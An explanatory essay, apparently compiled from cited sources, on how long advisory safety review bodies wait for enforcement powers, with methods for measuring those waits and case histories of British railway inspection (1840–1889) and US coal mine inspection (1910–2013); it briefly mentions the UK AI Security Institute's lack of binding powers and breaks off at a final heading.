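# How long advisory review bodies wait for binding powers, and the harms that come first

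## How the wait for binding powers is defined and measured

A safety review body is a committee, inspectorate or institute that examines the safety of other people's activities, such as running ferries or selling medicines. Many begin with only advisory power, which means they may examine, report and recommend, but nobody is legally required to follow their advice. Binding power is the authority, enforceable in court, to refuse, stop, order or penalise. Some bodies gain it soon after their founding, some much later, and some never.

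Reviewers who can see a danger often lack the power to stop it, partly because the power to review and the power to stop are legally separate, and a government can grant one without the other. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced AI models for the British government but has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article mostly about its American counterpart. The other reasons are political, and any theory of them has to fit the length of the waits, which is harder to measure than it looks.

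### From advice to command

A reviewer first needs access to what it reviews. British inspectors may enter any workplace without giving notice, according to Spelthorne Borough Council's *Health and Safety enforcement*; the provision on their powers is section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. A body without a right of entry can inspect only by invitation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, pointed to this weakness in a July 2026 report that described the AI Security Institute as reliant on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). An inspector who can enter a site but then only write a letter still has advisory power, because a right of entry obliges the owner to admit the inspector but not to deal with any danger inside.

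Further duties can attach to the letter. A duty to publish the findings lets the public see when a minister or owner ignores them. A duty to reply goes a little further. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes recommendations on transport safety in the United States, and the Secretary of Transportation must give a formal written response to each one within 90 days, under the statute in govinfo's *Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations*. The Secretary can refuse a recommendation but must explain why, and must propose a timetable for any that are accepted, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, a page of advice for recipients, lists "Please respond" as its first tip.

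A stop order is a binding instruction to halt an activity, or to withdraw people from it, until someone removes the danger. In British workplaces it is called a prohibition notice. Officers may issue one where an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury, and the business cannot resume until it has taken remedial action, according to Basingstoke and Deane Borough Council's *Enforcing health and safety*. The ban can start at once or after a set period. An appeal does not automatically lift it. The business has to ask an employment tribunal to suspend the notice until the hearing, according to *Types of notice*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. If an appeal lifted the notice automatically, people would be left exposed to the danger until the appeal was decided.

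A body can refuse a licence before an activity starts or when a permit comes up for renewal, but it can impose a fine only after somebody has broken a rule. If a licensing decision is delayed, the applicant bears the burden.

Not every body goes through these steps in order. Lichfield District Council's *Determining what action is appropriate* lists formal notices, licence refusals, civil penalties and prosecution among its officers' options "in no particular order", and some of the options exist only under particular laws. A ferry inspectorate could have the power to fine a company after a sinking but not to hold an overloaded ship in port. Anyone who gives a date for "binding power" therefore has to specify which power they mean.

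Writers on regulation often use another ladder, the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed in 1992. It concerns how regulators use powers they already hold. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes officers as beginning with persuasion and keeping coercion for last. The OECD wants legislation to allow explicitly for this range, from a simple warning to full sanctions. An inspector at the bottom of the pyramid may write the same letter as an inspector with no powers, but only the first can escalate if the recipient ignores it.

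A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature sets out its existence and duties, whether or not the act gives it binding powers. The NTSB has its own chapter of federal law but says it "can only make recommendations". In Britain, the AI minister has declined to rule out legislation on testing AI models before release. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports this as leaving open the possibility of a "statutory footing". Statutory footing alone would not settle whether a company must obey the testers.

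Mistaking a statute for a grant of binding powers makes waits look too short, because a body that is still waiting is counted as finished. In 2019, Benjamin Bagozzi and three colleagues developed a statistical correction for this type of error in political data. PoliSciData's *How Misclassified Failures Distort Survival Studies* explains that treating unfinished cases as finished leads to underestimates of how long things last.

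### Five dates and four intervals

Measuring a wait requires five dates: the founding of the review body, the prompting harm, the passage of the law, the day the power came into force, and its first recorded use. The prompting harm is the accident, failure or scandal that lawmakers cited when they granted the power. Only a law that grants a binding power ends the wait. Governments also respond to disasters in weaker ways. *Policy Shock*, a book on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes a range of responses that starts at "cosmetically masking inaction".

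The date a provision passes and the date it takes effect need to be recorded separately, because legislatures often pass provisions that take effect later. In May 2024, for example, the official online text of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* still carried a notice of changes that might come into force at a future date.

In an imaginary country, the legislature sets up a Ferry Safety Board in 1950 to inspect and advise. A ferry sinks in 1960 and another in 1970. In 1971 the legislature passes a law that lets the Board hold unsafe ships in port. The law takes effect in 1973, and the Board first detains a ship in 1980.

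| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding-to-power | Board created, 1950 | Power in force, 1973 | 23 years |
| Harm-to-law | Sinking, 1960 or 1970 | Law passed, 1971 | 11 years or 1 year |
| Law-to-force | Law passed, 1971 | Power in force, 1973 | 2 years |
| Force-to-use | Power in force, 1973 | First detention, 1980 | 7 years |

The founding-to-power interval is the most robust of the four, since it is 23 years whichever sinking the analyst chooses. The force-to-use interval is the hardest to interpret. Seven years without a detention could mean that the Board was timid, that shipowners repaired their vessels because they knew the Board could now detain them, or that the archive has a gap.

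Counting in whole years is also imprecise. If a ship sank in December 1970 and a law followed in January 1971, the wait was a few weeks. If the ship sank in January 1970 and the law followed in December 1971, it was nearly two years. A table would show both as "1 year". The analyst therefore needs the day and month to measure a short wait, though the difference hardly matters for a long one.

### Choosing the harm afterwards

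The ferry legislature took 11 years to act if the count starts at the earlier sinking, but less than a year if it starts at the later one, so critics and defenders can each pick the date that suits their argument. Starting from the harm that lawmakers cited limits that choice, and where they cited both sinkings, the entry should give both figures. There is a precedent for this method in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, which sort congressional testimony on earthquakes and hurricanes by whether it concerned a specific event. The method can still mislead, since a speaker may name the latest sinking because voters remember it, even when the earlier one was the reason for the bill.

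The date an analysis ends can mislead in the same way. To an analyst who stopped in 1965, the first sinking would have looked like a disaster that changed nothing. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, found this fault in a well-known argument by the economist Albert Hirschman, who expected Chile's competing interest groups to eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had dropped from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that the two years of low inflation were exceptions.

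### Bodies that are still waiting

Suppose the imaginary country has five review bodies. Three gained binding power after 5, 10 and 23 years, and two are still advisory after 40 and 60 years. The three finished waits average just under 13 years, with a median of 10. Including the other two raises the median to 23 years and the average to at least 27.6, which is still growing.

The two unfinished waits are right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before binding powers arrived. *Event History Methods* (Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey, 2010) sets out the standard treatment. Let T be the length of a wait. The survivor function, S(t) = Pr(T ≥ t), is the probability that a wait lasts at least t years. The hazard rate, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), is the rate at which bodies still without binding powers gain them at time t. Here f(t) is the density of waits that end at time t.

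In the example, one of five bodies gained binding powers in year 5, one of the remaining four in year 10, and one of the remaining three in year 23. The two bodies still waiting count in all three denominators. Adding a sixth body that is only three years old would change none of the fractions, because nobody yet knows whether it will gain powers in year 5. Omitting this body from the record would be a mistake, but treating its incomplete wait as a completed wait of three years would be worse.

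Basic versions of these models assume that every body eventually gains binding powers, but some may never do so. "Cure" models, also known as split-population models, relax this assumption by estimating the chance that a given case will never reach the event. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, recommend these models but warn that politics changes, so a government predicted never to adopt a policy may still adopt it.

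Their own experiment suggests how little can be concluded from a short list of cases. They took 83 policies, each adopted by at least 42 American states, and ran the same statistical model on each policy repeatedly, adding the adoptions year by year. The estimated influence of neighbouring states changed substantially until roughly 20 states had adopted a policy, and even after that its statistical significance could come and go. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the neighbour effect was not significant at 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and regained it by 48. Review bodies with well-dated histories are fewer than that and far less alike than American states, so it is sensible to use their intervals to describe each wait and to be cautious about inferring a general rule from the average.

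Mallinson and Jansa also report the criticism that scholars in their field mostly study policies that spread widely, and so acquire a "pro-innovation bias". A history that covered only inspectorates that won their powers would be biased in the same way.

### Harm first, law second

The ferry law came a year after a sinking, and lawmakers mentioned the sinking. Knowing whether disasters produce binding powers also requires examining disasters with no such law afterward and laws with no disaster beforehand. As Geddes points out, studying only the successes shows what they share, but not whether the failures share it too.

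One of Geddes's tests closely resembles the problem here. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. Geddes took Latin American countries with the social structure that the theory requires, and checked whether a revolution came within 20 years of a lost war that had involved invasion or loss of territory. One such defeat was followed by a revolution and seven were not, while two revolutions came without a defeat. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because she had not chosen the countries at random. The 20-year window was her own judgement of a reasonable time, and a choice like that can determine the result. For example, the ferry disaster of 1960 counts as having produced a law if the window is fifteen years, but not if it is five.

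Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples of crises without significant regulatory change, and they give the Acid Rain Program of the 1990 Clean Air Act as an example of change without a preceding crisis. They add that a regular link between crisis and regulation would not by itself explain what drives it. If officials had drafted the ferry bill in 1968, the sinking of 1970 might have helped it pass but could not have been the source of the idea. The harm-to-law interval would be one year whether the bill was drafted before or after the sinking.

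The finished cases are still useful. Balleisen and colleagues chose episodes in which regulation typically did change because they were asking how it changes, not whether it does. Geddes also considers such studies ideal for working out in detail how something comes about. The choice of comparison group remains contentious, and *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, describes debates that stall over it. For review bodies, the group could be all advisory bodies, only those that asked for more power, or only those whose field suffered a disaster. The first option would include bodies that never wanted binding powers, which are poor examples of a long wait.

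### Promotion and replacement

Binding power can come through promotion or replacement. In promotion, the advisory body itself receives the power, as the Ferry Safety Board did. In replacement, lawmakers create a new body with the power, and the old one closes or continues as an adviser. MLex reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a dedicated British AI regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms are discovered. This would be replacement if the regulator were a new organisation, or promotion if Parliament gave the same powers to the AI Security Institute.

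The wait has to be measured from the founding of the first body that reviewed the activity, even if that body no longer exists. If the legislature had closed the Board in 1973 and opened a Ferry Authority with detention powers on the same day, the Authority would have had binding powers from its founding, and a survey of existing regulators would show no wait, even though passengers had waited 23 years.

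Abolished bodies are easy to miss, and leaving them out can distort the findings even when the list of existing bodies is complete. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even data sets covering every country give misleading results if the cause under study also affected which countries survived. They distinguish this from selecting cases by their outcome. A study of how disasters affect review bodies would have the same problem if governments tend to abolish these bodies after a disaster.

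Event history analysis separates such endings by treating them as competing risks. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey give the example of legislators, who may leave office through retirement, scandal or defeat, and note that a single factor can have opposite effects on different exits. A major disaster might well make replacement more likely and promotion less likely, if lawmakers blame the old inspectors for missing the danger. A single column headed "gained power" would hide both effects.

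## British railway inspectors, 1840 to 1889

Britain's railway inspectors, many of them army engineers, reported to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. Within two years of the first inspections, they could have a dangerous new line kept closed. Nobody could order safety equipment on lines already carrying passengers until 1889, forty-nine years after inspections began. Parliament granted that power 79 days after a collision near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, killed about 80 people. Both powers went to the Board itself, so both count as promotion.

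| Law | What the Board could compel | What it could only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Notice of openings, returns of accidents, entry for inspectors | Any repair or delay, even on an unfinished line |
| 1842 | Postponement of an unsafe opening; a few matters on open lines, such as level-crossing gates | Equipment and working methods on open lines |
| 1871 | Accident returns; inspection of new works on old lines | Whatever an accident inquiry found necessary |
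| 1873 and 1878 | Returns on signalling (1873) and brakes (1878) | Adoption of the equipment on old lines |
| 1889 | Block signalling, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines | Other precautions, such as safer couplings |

### New lines, 1840 to 1842

The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* (vLex), dated 10 August 1840, required a company to give a month's notice before opening a line. Inspectors could enter at any reasonable time to examine the track, buildings, engines and carriages. Nobody could become an inspector within a year of serving as a director or officer of a railway company. The Board of Trade could veto bye-laws that companies imposed on the public, but it could not delay an opening, so once the month was up a company could run trains even on track that an inspector had found half-finished.

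The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* gave the Board of Trade power to delay the opening of an unsafe line. It passed on 30 July 1842, 719 days after the 1840 act, and took effect the same day. Its preamble gives public safety as the reason and mentions no accident. An inspector first had to report in writing that opening the line would endanger the public because the works were incomplete or the company lacked the means to work the line properly. The Board could then postpone the opening for up to a month, and again after each further bad report. A company that opened anyway faced a fine of £20 a day. A postponement order was binding only if the Board delivered the inspector's report with it.

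The Board of Trade did use the power. In June 1858 the Belfast and County Down Railway certified that it would never run more than one train at a time between Comber and Ballynahinch. The Board nonetheless ordered a month's postponement in a letter of 17 July, based on an inspector's report.

The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, extended the opening procedure to new stations, junctions and level crossings on existing railways, but not to the rest of those lines. The Board let companies open new single-track lines if the directors undertook to use one of three approved methods of keeping trains apart. However, the MP Francis Channing told the Commons in 1886 that he believed no court could enforce these undertakings, according to Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*.

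### What the inspectors recommended

Early railways kept trains apart by time. A signalman held each train until a few minutes after the previous one had left, which gave no protection if that train broke down out of sight. The block system keeps trains apart by distance. *Block Signalling*, a chapter of an 1877 manual reproduced on ekeving.se, defines it as dividing the line into sections and allowing only one train at a time on the same rails in each section. Another chapter on the site traces the principle to William Fothergill Cooke's 1842 pamphlet *Telegraphic Railways*. In an 1856 Board of Trade accident report, the inspector Captain Tyler called five-minute intervals "inadequate to secure the public safety" in cases like the one he had investigated.

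Interlocking protects junctions by connecting the signal levers to the levers for the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A signalman then cannot signal a train to proceed while the points are set the wrong way or a conflicting route is open.

A continuous brake acts on vehicles along the whole train, so stopping does not depend on the engine and a few guards turning hand brakes. In the simpler kind, the driver applies the brake through a pipe, and if the train breaks in two, the rear part loses its brake. An automatic brake comes on by itself if the pipe breaks. After trials at Newark, the Board sent companies a circular asking for brakes that were instantaneous, self-acting and continuous. Charles Francis Adams, an American writer on railways, called the result a "battle royal of the brakes" in *Railroad Accidents* (Catskill Archive). Only two designs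 met all the Board's requirements, and many were not intended to.

Inspectors repeated their recommendations for years. Reporting on an accident at Cowdenbeath in 1882, one inspector wrote that urgent protests had again and again failed to get the North British Railway to adopt the block system on its Fife branches, where there had been repeated fatal accidents. According to Hansard, Channing read this to the Commons four years later and asked whether it was right to wait until repeated disasters had "quickened the sense of duty".

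### Reports in place of orders

Inspectors had been investigating accidents long before an 1871 act gave their inquiries a formal basis. They investigated 71 in 1856 alone, according to that year's general report on ekeving.se. The 1871 act did not make their findings binding. Under two later laws, companies only had to report how far they had adopted certain safety measures. The reports covered the block system and interlocking from 1873, and continuous brakes from 1878. The publicity was meant to bring slow companies into line.

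According to British History Online, a Royal Commission on railway accidents was appointed on 8 June 1874 and reported on 2 February 1877. It favoured giving the Board of Trade more power. The government replied that it would first ask the companies what they would do voluntarily (Hansard, 9 April 1877). Later that month, the Prime Minister, Lord Beaconsfield, told the Lords that companies listened to the Board's suggestions as attentively as if legislation backed them, according to Hansard.

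*First Principles of Railway Signalling*, a textbook published after the 1889 act, credits the Board of Trade with a "moral authority" well beyond its legal powers. The Board also had influence that no safety law gave it, because a company that wanted to expand needed a private act of Parliament. The Board sometimes obstructed the company's bill until it agreed to improve its old lines. Mundella, the President of the Board in 1886, told the Commons about a badly equipped railway that had accident after accident. His predecessor, Joseph Chamberlain, could do nothing until the company applied for further powers, and then he insisted on interlocking. According to Hansard's report of the debate, Channing thought the Board should have this authority by statute and not "by stratagem and obstruction".

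The returns showed that by the end of 1885 companies worked 9,583 of their 10,479 miles of double track on the block system. Mundella gave this as over 92%, though it works out at 91.4%, and he put most of the shortfall down to poverty. Companies had made less progress with brakes. Channing said the London and North-Western, which he ranked as perhaps the greatest line in the country, still had an outdated brake on nearly half its stock, though one of its directors denied that the brake was outdated.

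These figures make the companies look somewhat better than they were. The companies reported the figures themselves, and Channing gave examples of lines where the practice differed from the return. The Somerset and Dorset Railway had reported strict block working on its single line, but after a fatal accident it emerged that an official in Bath was arranging by telegraph where trains should pass each other. Mundella's block figure also covered only double track, and the Armagh collision happened on a single line.

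### The case against compulsion

Opponents of a stronger Board mainly objected that it would blur responsibility. If the state told a company which brake to fit, the company could blame the state when the brake failed. In April 1877, according to Hansard, Viscount Bury asked the Lords to resolve that interference in railway management increased danger "by dividing responsibility". He added that making a device compulsory would stop anyone from improving on it. Bury also said that Captain Tyler, an inspector who had criticised time intervals in 1856, considered it extremely unwise to make the Board choose between rival brakes.

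Bury preferred a law that set out the requirements itself and let the Board waive them where it saw fit. Other opponents worried about money. In 1886 Robertson, an MP who had built railways in Wales, warned that rules designed for express trains would ruin poor companies whose trains ran slowly.

The MP George Bentinck had already answered the argument about responsibility in 1865, when he said that government rules would add to directors' duties without removing any, according to Hansard. Channing disputed that companies felt much responsibility to begin with. He said compensation for injuries cost them between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny per train mile, against total running costs of about 30 to 36 pence. He called that less than 1%, although his figures give a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. He also said that when people died, the courts tried signalmen and drivers but never directors.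 A director of the Caledonian Railway answered that a single recent accident had cost his company £55,000, about 1% of dividend. Both speeches are in Hansard, but neither settles the matter, because a company could fear a rare large bill and still put off an expense that was certain.

### Armagh, 12 June 1889

Major-General Hutchinson inspected the site for the Board and reported on 8 July. The local genealogy website Sinton Family Trees has transcribed his report in *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002).

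An excursion train carrying Sunday school children and other passengers left Armagh for the seaside with fifteen carriages and vans, two more than its driver had expected. It stalled on a steep climb about 200 yards from the top. Elliott, the railway clerk in charge, decided to take it up in two parts, so the crew uncoupled the rear ten vehicles. The train had the simpler, non-automatic brake, and disconnecting its pipe left the rear part held only by a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels. When the driver eased back to get the front part moving, he bumped the rear part, and it rolled down the hill. After about a mile and a half, at perhaps 40 miles an hour, it hit the next passenger train coming up from Armagh.

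By 8 July, 78 passengers had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and another 260 had been injured. Staff had locked many of the carriage doors, and Hutchinson thought this had very probably stopped some passengers from getting out in time.

Hutchinson blamed Elliott most. In an experiment with a similar train, the hand brake held the ten vehicles even when the engine bumped them, so he concluded that the guard had not put it on fully or that a passenger had loosened it. He wrote that an automatic brake would still "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. Block working would only have made it less severe, because the second train would have been standing at Armagh station. His explanation did not involve interlocking.

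The line had opened in August 1864, before the Board began requiring the block system on new lines, and the Board had no power to impose it on a line already open. According to Hansard, the President of the Board, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, confirmed in the Commons on 15 July that the line's owner, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements.

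### The act of 30 August 1889

Hicks Beach had promised a bill on brakes if Hutchinson's report showed that an automatic brake would have prevented the Armagh collision. He introduced one on 15 July, a week after the report. It also covered the couplings between wagons, and these clauses met what he called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard, 23 July). He withdrew the bill and introduced a narrower one on 30 July. Defending it on 2 August, he quoted Hutchinson on Armagh but also described accidents from 1888 that block working, interlocking or better brakes might have prevented (Hansard, 2 August). Armagh prompted the legislation, but it supported the case for brakes far better than the case for block working or interlocking.

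The couplings clause would have protected railway workers, who were crushed between wagons one at a time. Mundella had counted 6,584 deaths among railway workers in eleven years, compared with six passengers killed in train accidents in 1885. M'Laren, an MP who wanted the clause restored, blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies for its removal. Within weeks of the collision, Parliament had acted on the danger to passengers but postponed action on the danger to workers, which killed more people.

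The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August and took effect that day, since it set no later starting date. It allowed the Board to order any railway company, after hearing the company, to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes by a set date. If a company disobeyed, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal, to enforce the order. Companies could borrow to pay for the work.

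The act became law 79 days after the Armagh disaster, which got a stalled policy through Parliament. The Royal Commission had recommended wider powers twelve and a half years before the act, and Chamberlain and Channing had introduced bills in 1884 and 1886. The act's brake conditions, including durable materials and daily use, closely follow the Board's old circular.

The act also partly met the objections. Lord Balfour told the Lords on 22 August, according to Hansard, that the Board would prescribe no brake by name and would accept any that met five conditions. Companies could therefore still choose their brakes, and inventors could still improve them. The Board could also make exceptions for particular lines, which answered part of Robertson's complaint about poor lines. By November 1890 it was revising a draft order for the Festiniog Railway, a small Welsh slate line. An inspector quoted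 in Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14* advised enforcing the brake and block requirements and stopping the company from running trains with 70 to 85 slate wagons behind the passenger carriages.

### Were the opponents right?

Most companies adopted the block system without an order, as predicted. Train accidents also became less deadly before 1889. Mundella's figures show 76 passengers killed in 1874, 29 in 1880 and 6 in 1885. He called the decline since 1880 steady, although 31 died in 1884. The risk fell from one death in 5.5 million journeys in 1874 to one in 116 million in 1885.

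But these averages were little help to passengers whose railway company had not followed the inspectors' advice. The Armagh accident alone killed more passengers than the 66 Mundella had counted for the four years from 1882 to 1885. Compulsion mattered most for the companies at the bottom of the list, which the advisory system influenced least.

A fall in deaths after 1889 would not disprove the claim that state orders make railway companies careless, because deaths were already falling and one bad collision can dominate a year's total. Comparing new lines with old ones is a better test. The Board had been able to refuse to let new lines open since 1842, and had insisted on block working there for years before the Armagh collision. If orders made companies careless, the newer lines should have been more dangerous than the old ones. Bury mentioned the Board's control over openings in his 1877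 speech, but he gave no example of a line that it had made less safe.

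## American coal mine inspectors, 1910 to 2013

Congress created the federal Bureau of Mines on 1 July 1910, but 42 years passed before a statute let its inspectors stop work in a dangerous coal mine. Mandatory fines for safety violations became law 59 and a half years after the Bureau's creation. Explosions sped up the passage of both laws. The stop-order law came 208 days after one at the Orient No. 2 mine in Illinois, and the law on fines 405 days after one at Farmington, West Virginia.

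| Law | What federal inspectors gained | Disaster before it | Disaster to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Research and investigation only | Monongah, 1907: 362 dead | About two and a half years |
| 1941 | Right of entry | None identified | n/a |
| 1947 | A safety code they could not enforce | Centralia, 1947: 111 dead | Under a year |
| 1952 | Stop orders, for some mines and some dangers | Orient No. 2, 1951: 119 dead | 208 days |
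| 1966 | Authority over small underground mines | None identified | n/a |
| 1969 | Mandatory fines, criminal penalties, surface mines | Farmington, 1968: 78 dead | 405 days |
| 1977 | A power against repeat offenders, held by a new agency | Scotia, 1976: 26 dead | 20 months |

The link between disaster and law is stronger in some rows than in others. Truman (1952) named Orient No. 2 and Centralia in a letter asking the leaders of Congress for enforcement powers, and the Senate's report on the 1977 act discussed Scotia. The link is weaker for Monongah, which had the highest official death toll of any American mine disaster but was one of several explosions that preceded the Bureau's founding.

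### Research, then entry

A bill for a federal mining bureau was before Congress in 1865, according to *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* (Forbes, 1954). Little happened until the first decade of the twentieth century, when more than 2,000 coal miners were dying every year. That figure comes from *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation*, by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines today.

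The Bureau's first engineers studied why coal mines explode. Methane from the seam can ignite, and so can fine coal dust in the air. A dust explosion is especially dangerous because the blast stirs up more dust ahead of it, which then burns. The standard precaution is rock dusting, in which miners spread powdered limestone through the workings so that the mixed dust will not carry a flame. Forbes writes that the Bureau soon worked out the main causes and remedies and shared them with the industry, but that disasters continued with "disheartening frequency".

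For almost 31 years the Bureau's staff had no right to enter a mine and check whether anyone had followed this advice. An act of 7 May 1941 gave them that right but set no safety rules. *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, a Russell Sage Foundation study of the explosions of 1940, noted that the act still gave no power to make companies comply. The study nonetheless predicted that the right of entry would raise the standard of inspection by the states, which had their own mining laws and inspectors.

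In 1942 federal inspectors visited 886 mines employing about 258,000 men, roughly 40% to 45% of producing mines. Coal Age (2012), a trade magazine, reports that fatality rates were almost unchanged the following year. These rates are a poor test of advisory inspection because mines were under wartime pressure to produce coal, and federal inspectors had not yet visited more than half of them.

### Centralia, 25 March 1947

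The Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine, in southern Illinois, exploded at 3:26 p.m., while miners were setting off charges at the end of the shift. A badly placed charge, or one packed with coal dust, ignited the dust in the air. Of the 142 men underground, 111 died.

The Bureau's investigators found the mine exceedingly dry and dusty, according to the summary of their report in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*. Inspectors had been recommending rock dust, but the company had spread it along the main haulage routes and not in the rooms where men dug coal, stopping 500 to 1,000 feet short of the working faces. The explosion ran through all the active rooms and died out when it reached the rock-dusted stretches.

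Inspectors had described these conditions for years. *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster* (Boomhower, 2018) retells an investigation that the journalist John Bartlow Martin published in *Harper's* in 1948, based on the files of the Illinois Department of Mines and Minerals. The state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, had repeatedly reported that the mine was dangerously dusty and could explode. Robert Medill, the department's director, never saw the first thirteen reports. His deputy read some of them, and the department sent form letters to the company's Chicago office saying that it agreed with Scanlan. The company neither made the recommended changes nor answered the letters. Federal inspectors, who began inspecting in 1942, found the same violations and made the same recommendations, which the company also ignored.

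About a year before the explosion, four officials of the local miners' union wrote to the governor of Illinois, asking him to "please save our lives" by making the department enforce the law. Three of the four died in the mine. The governor said afterwards that a committee had investigated and reported that the complaint sounded a good deal worse than it was. *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2015) reports that federal inspectors found serious violations twice in the six months before the explosion, the second time five days before it. State inspectors had also visited about a week before it. A company officer told the Associated Press that the company had been working on the recommendations but could not carry them all out within a few days.

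Inspectors had some power to close mines in March 1947. Medill said that state inspectors could in theory close an unsafe mine, though by custom they consulted him first. The federal government was running the Centralia mine, having taken possession of the country's soft-coal mines during a national strike in 1946. While it held them, federal inspectors had temporary authority to close any mine they considered imminently dangerous, according to Westfield (1962), in *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*. Neither state nor federal inspectors closed the Centralia mine before it exploded. Nine days after the explosion, John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, told a congressional subcommittee that the Secretary of the Interior, Julius Krug, had now found 518 unsafe mines to shut down. In the excerpt in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*, Lewis asks God to forgive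 Krug for not finding them sooner. Lewis was Krug's opponent and wanted him to take the blame, but closures on that scale suggest that the government had been slow to use its authority.

Truman later told Congress that most mining deaths could surely have been avoided if the Interior Department had been able to enforce federal standards. Centralia only weakly supports that claim, because the department was operating the mine under its own safety code and could have closed it, but left the danger in place.

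Congress had the Bureau's report on Centralia, which is an appendix to the April hearings, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. Congress' *Welfare of miners*. The law that followed in 1947 created the first federal safety standards for soft-coal mines and let inspectors notify the operator and the state agency of any violation. In Illinois, that agency had answered Scanlan's warnings with form letters. The law contained no means of enforcement and expired after a year, according to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*.

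The government returned the mines to their owners on 30 June 1947, 97 days after the explosion, and the inspectors' temporary power to close them ended the same day. They did not have a similar power again for five years. If the temporary power counted, the founding-to-power interval would be about 36 years instead of 42. The longer figure is better here because the temporary power came from the government's position as temporary operator and no statute protected it.

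### Stop orders, with exceptions

An explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine in West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners on 21 December 1951. Truman wrote to Congress 32 days later, when bills to grant enforcement powers were already pending, and signed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act on 16 July 1952. The 208 days from the explosion to the signing therefore show how long it took to pass existing proposals. The other disaster he cited, at Centralia, happened five years and nearly four months before he signed the Act.

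The act let federal inspectors issue withdrawal orders, the American term for stop orders, when miners were in imminent danger or a company failed to correct a less serious violation. The existing advisory body, the Bureau of Mines, gained this power itself, as the Board of Trade did in Britain. The act kept the inspection law of 1941 as a separate title headed "Advisory Powers", according to the Bureau's *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-62*.

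Truman was unhappy with the bill he signed and listed its defects in a statement published by the Truman Library (1952). Mines with fewer than 15 people working underground did not have to comply, even if a major disaster was imminent. Many of these mines were hazardous, and their owners could go on treating an inspector's findings as advice. Other clauses exempted dangerous electrical equipment and faulty ventilation systems, which had caused most of the recent disasters. Truman understood that these exemptions were meant to spare the industry the expense, and he warned that mines could remain unsafe for years before they had to comply. He also expected the rules on appeals and postponements to make effective enforcement exceedingly difficult, if not impossible.

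His strongest objection was that the act dealt only with major disasters from explosions, fires, floods and accidents to the trains and hoists that carried miners. Such disasters had caused about 7% of coal mining deaths over the previous 20 years. The act would not prevent the other 93%, most of which happened in accidents too small to reach the national news. Britain's Parliament had done much the same in 1889, when it legislated on railway collisions but dropped the clause on wagon couplings.

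The act also allowed financial penalties only for disobeying a withdrawal order or keeping an inspector out, not for breaking a safety standard. A company could therefore ignore a standard without penalty until an inspector arrived, then correct the fault in time to avoid an order. Congress exempted surface mines from the act altogether.

### Small mines, fines and a new agency

A 1966 amendment extended the act to small underground mines, 14 years after Truman complained of their exemption. It also let inspectors order miners out when a company repeatedly and inexcusably failed to meet the standards.

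On 20 November 1968 an explosion at Farmington killed 78 miners. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969. Most earlier laws had been full of loopholes or short of money for enforcement, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*. The new act made fines mandatory for all violations and made knowing and wilful violations a crime, according to MSHA's *1969*. It covered surface mines and required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine. Miners could now request a federal inspection, which the Centralia union could not do when it wrote to the governor.

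The government soon used the power to fine. It collected $100,000 in 1970, $4.7 million in 1974 and more than $8.5 million in 1976, according to Coal Age.

The Bureau was still also responsible for helping to develop the country's mineral resources, and a body that promotes mining may be reluctant to close mines. In 1973 the Secretary of the Interior moved enforcement to a separate agency within his department to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 moved it again, to the Department of Labor, and renamed the agency MSHA. It also put coal and other mines under a single law and set up an independent Review Commission to hear challenges to most of MSHA's enforcement actions. The inspectors had by then held binding powers for about 25 years, so the change of agency did not lengthen the original wait.

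### Deaths before and after the acts

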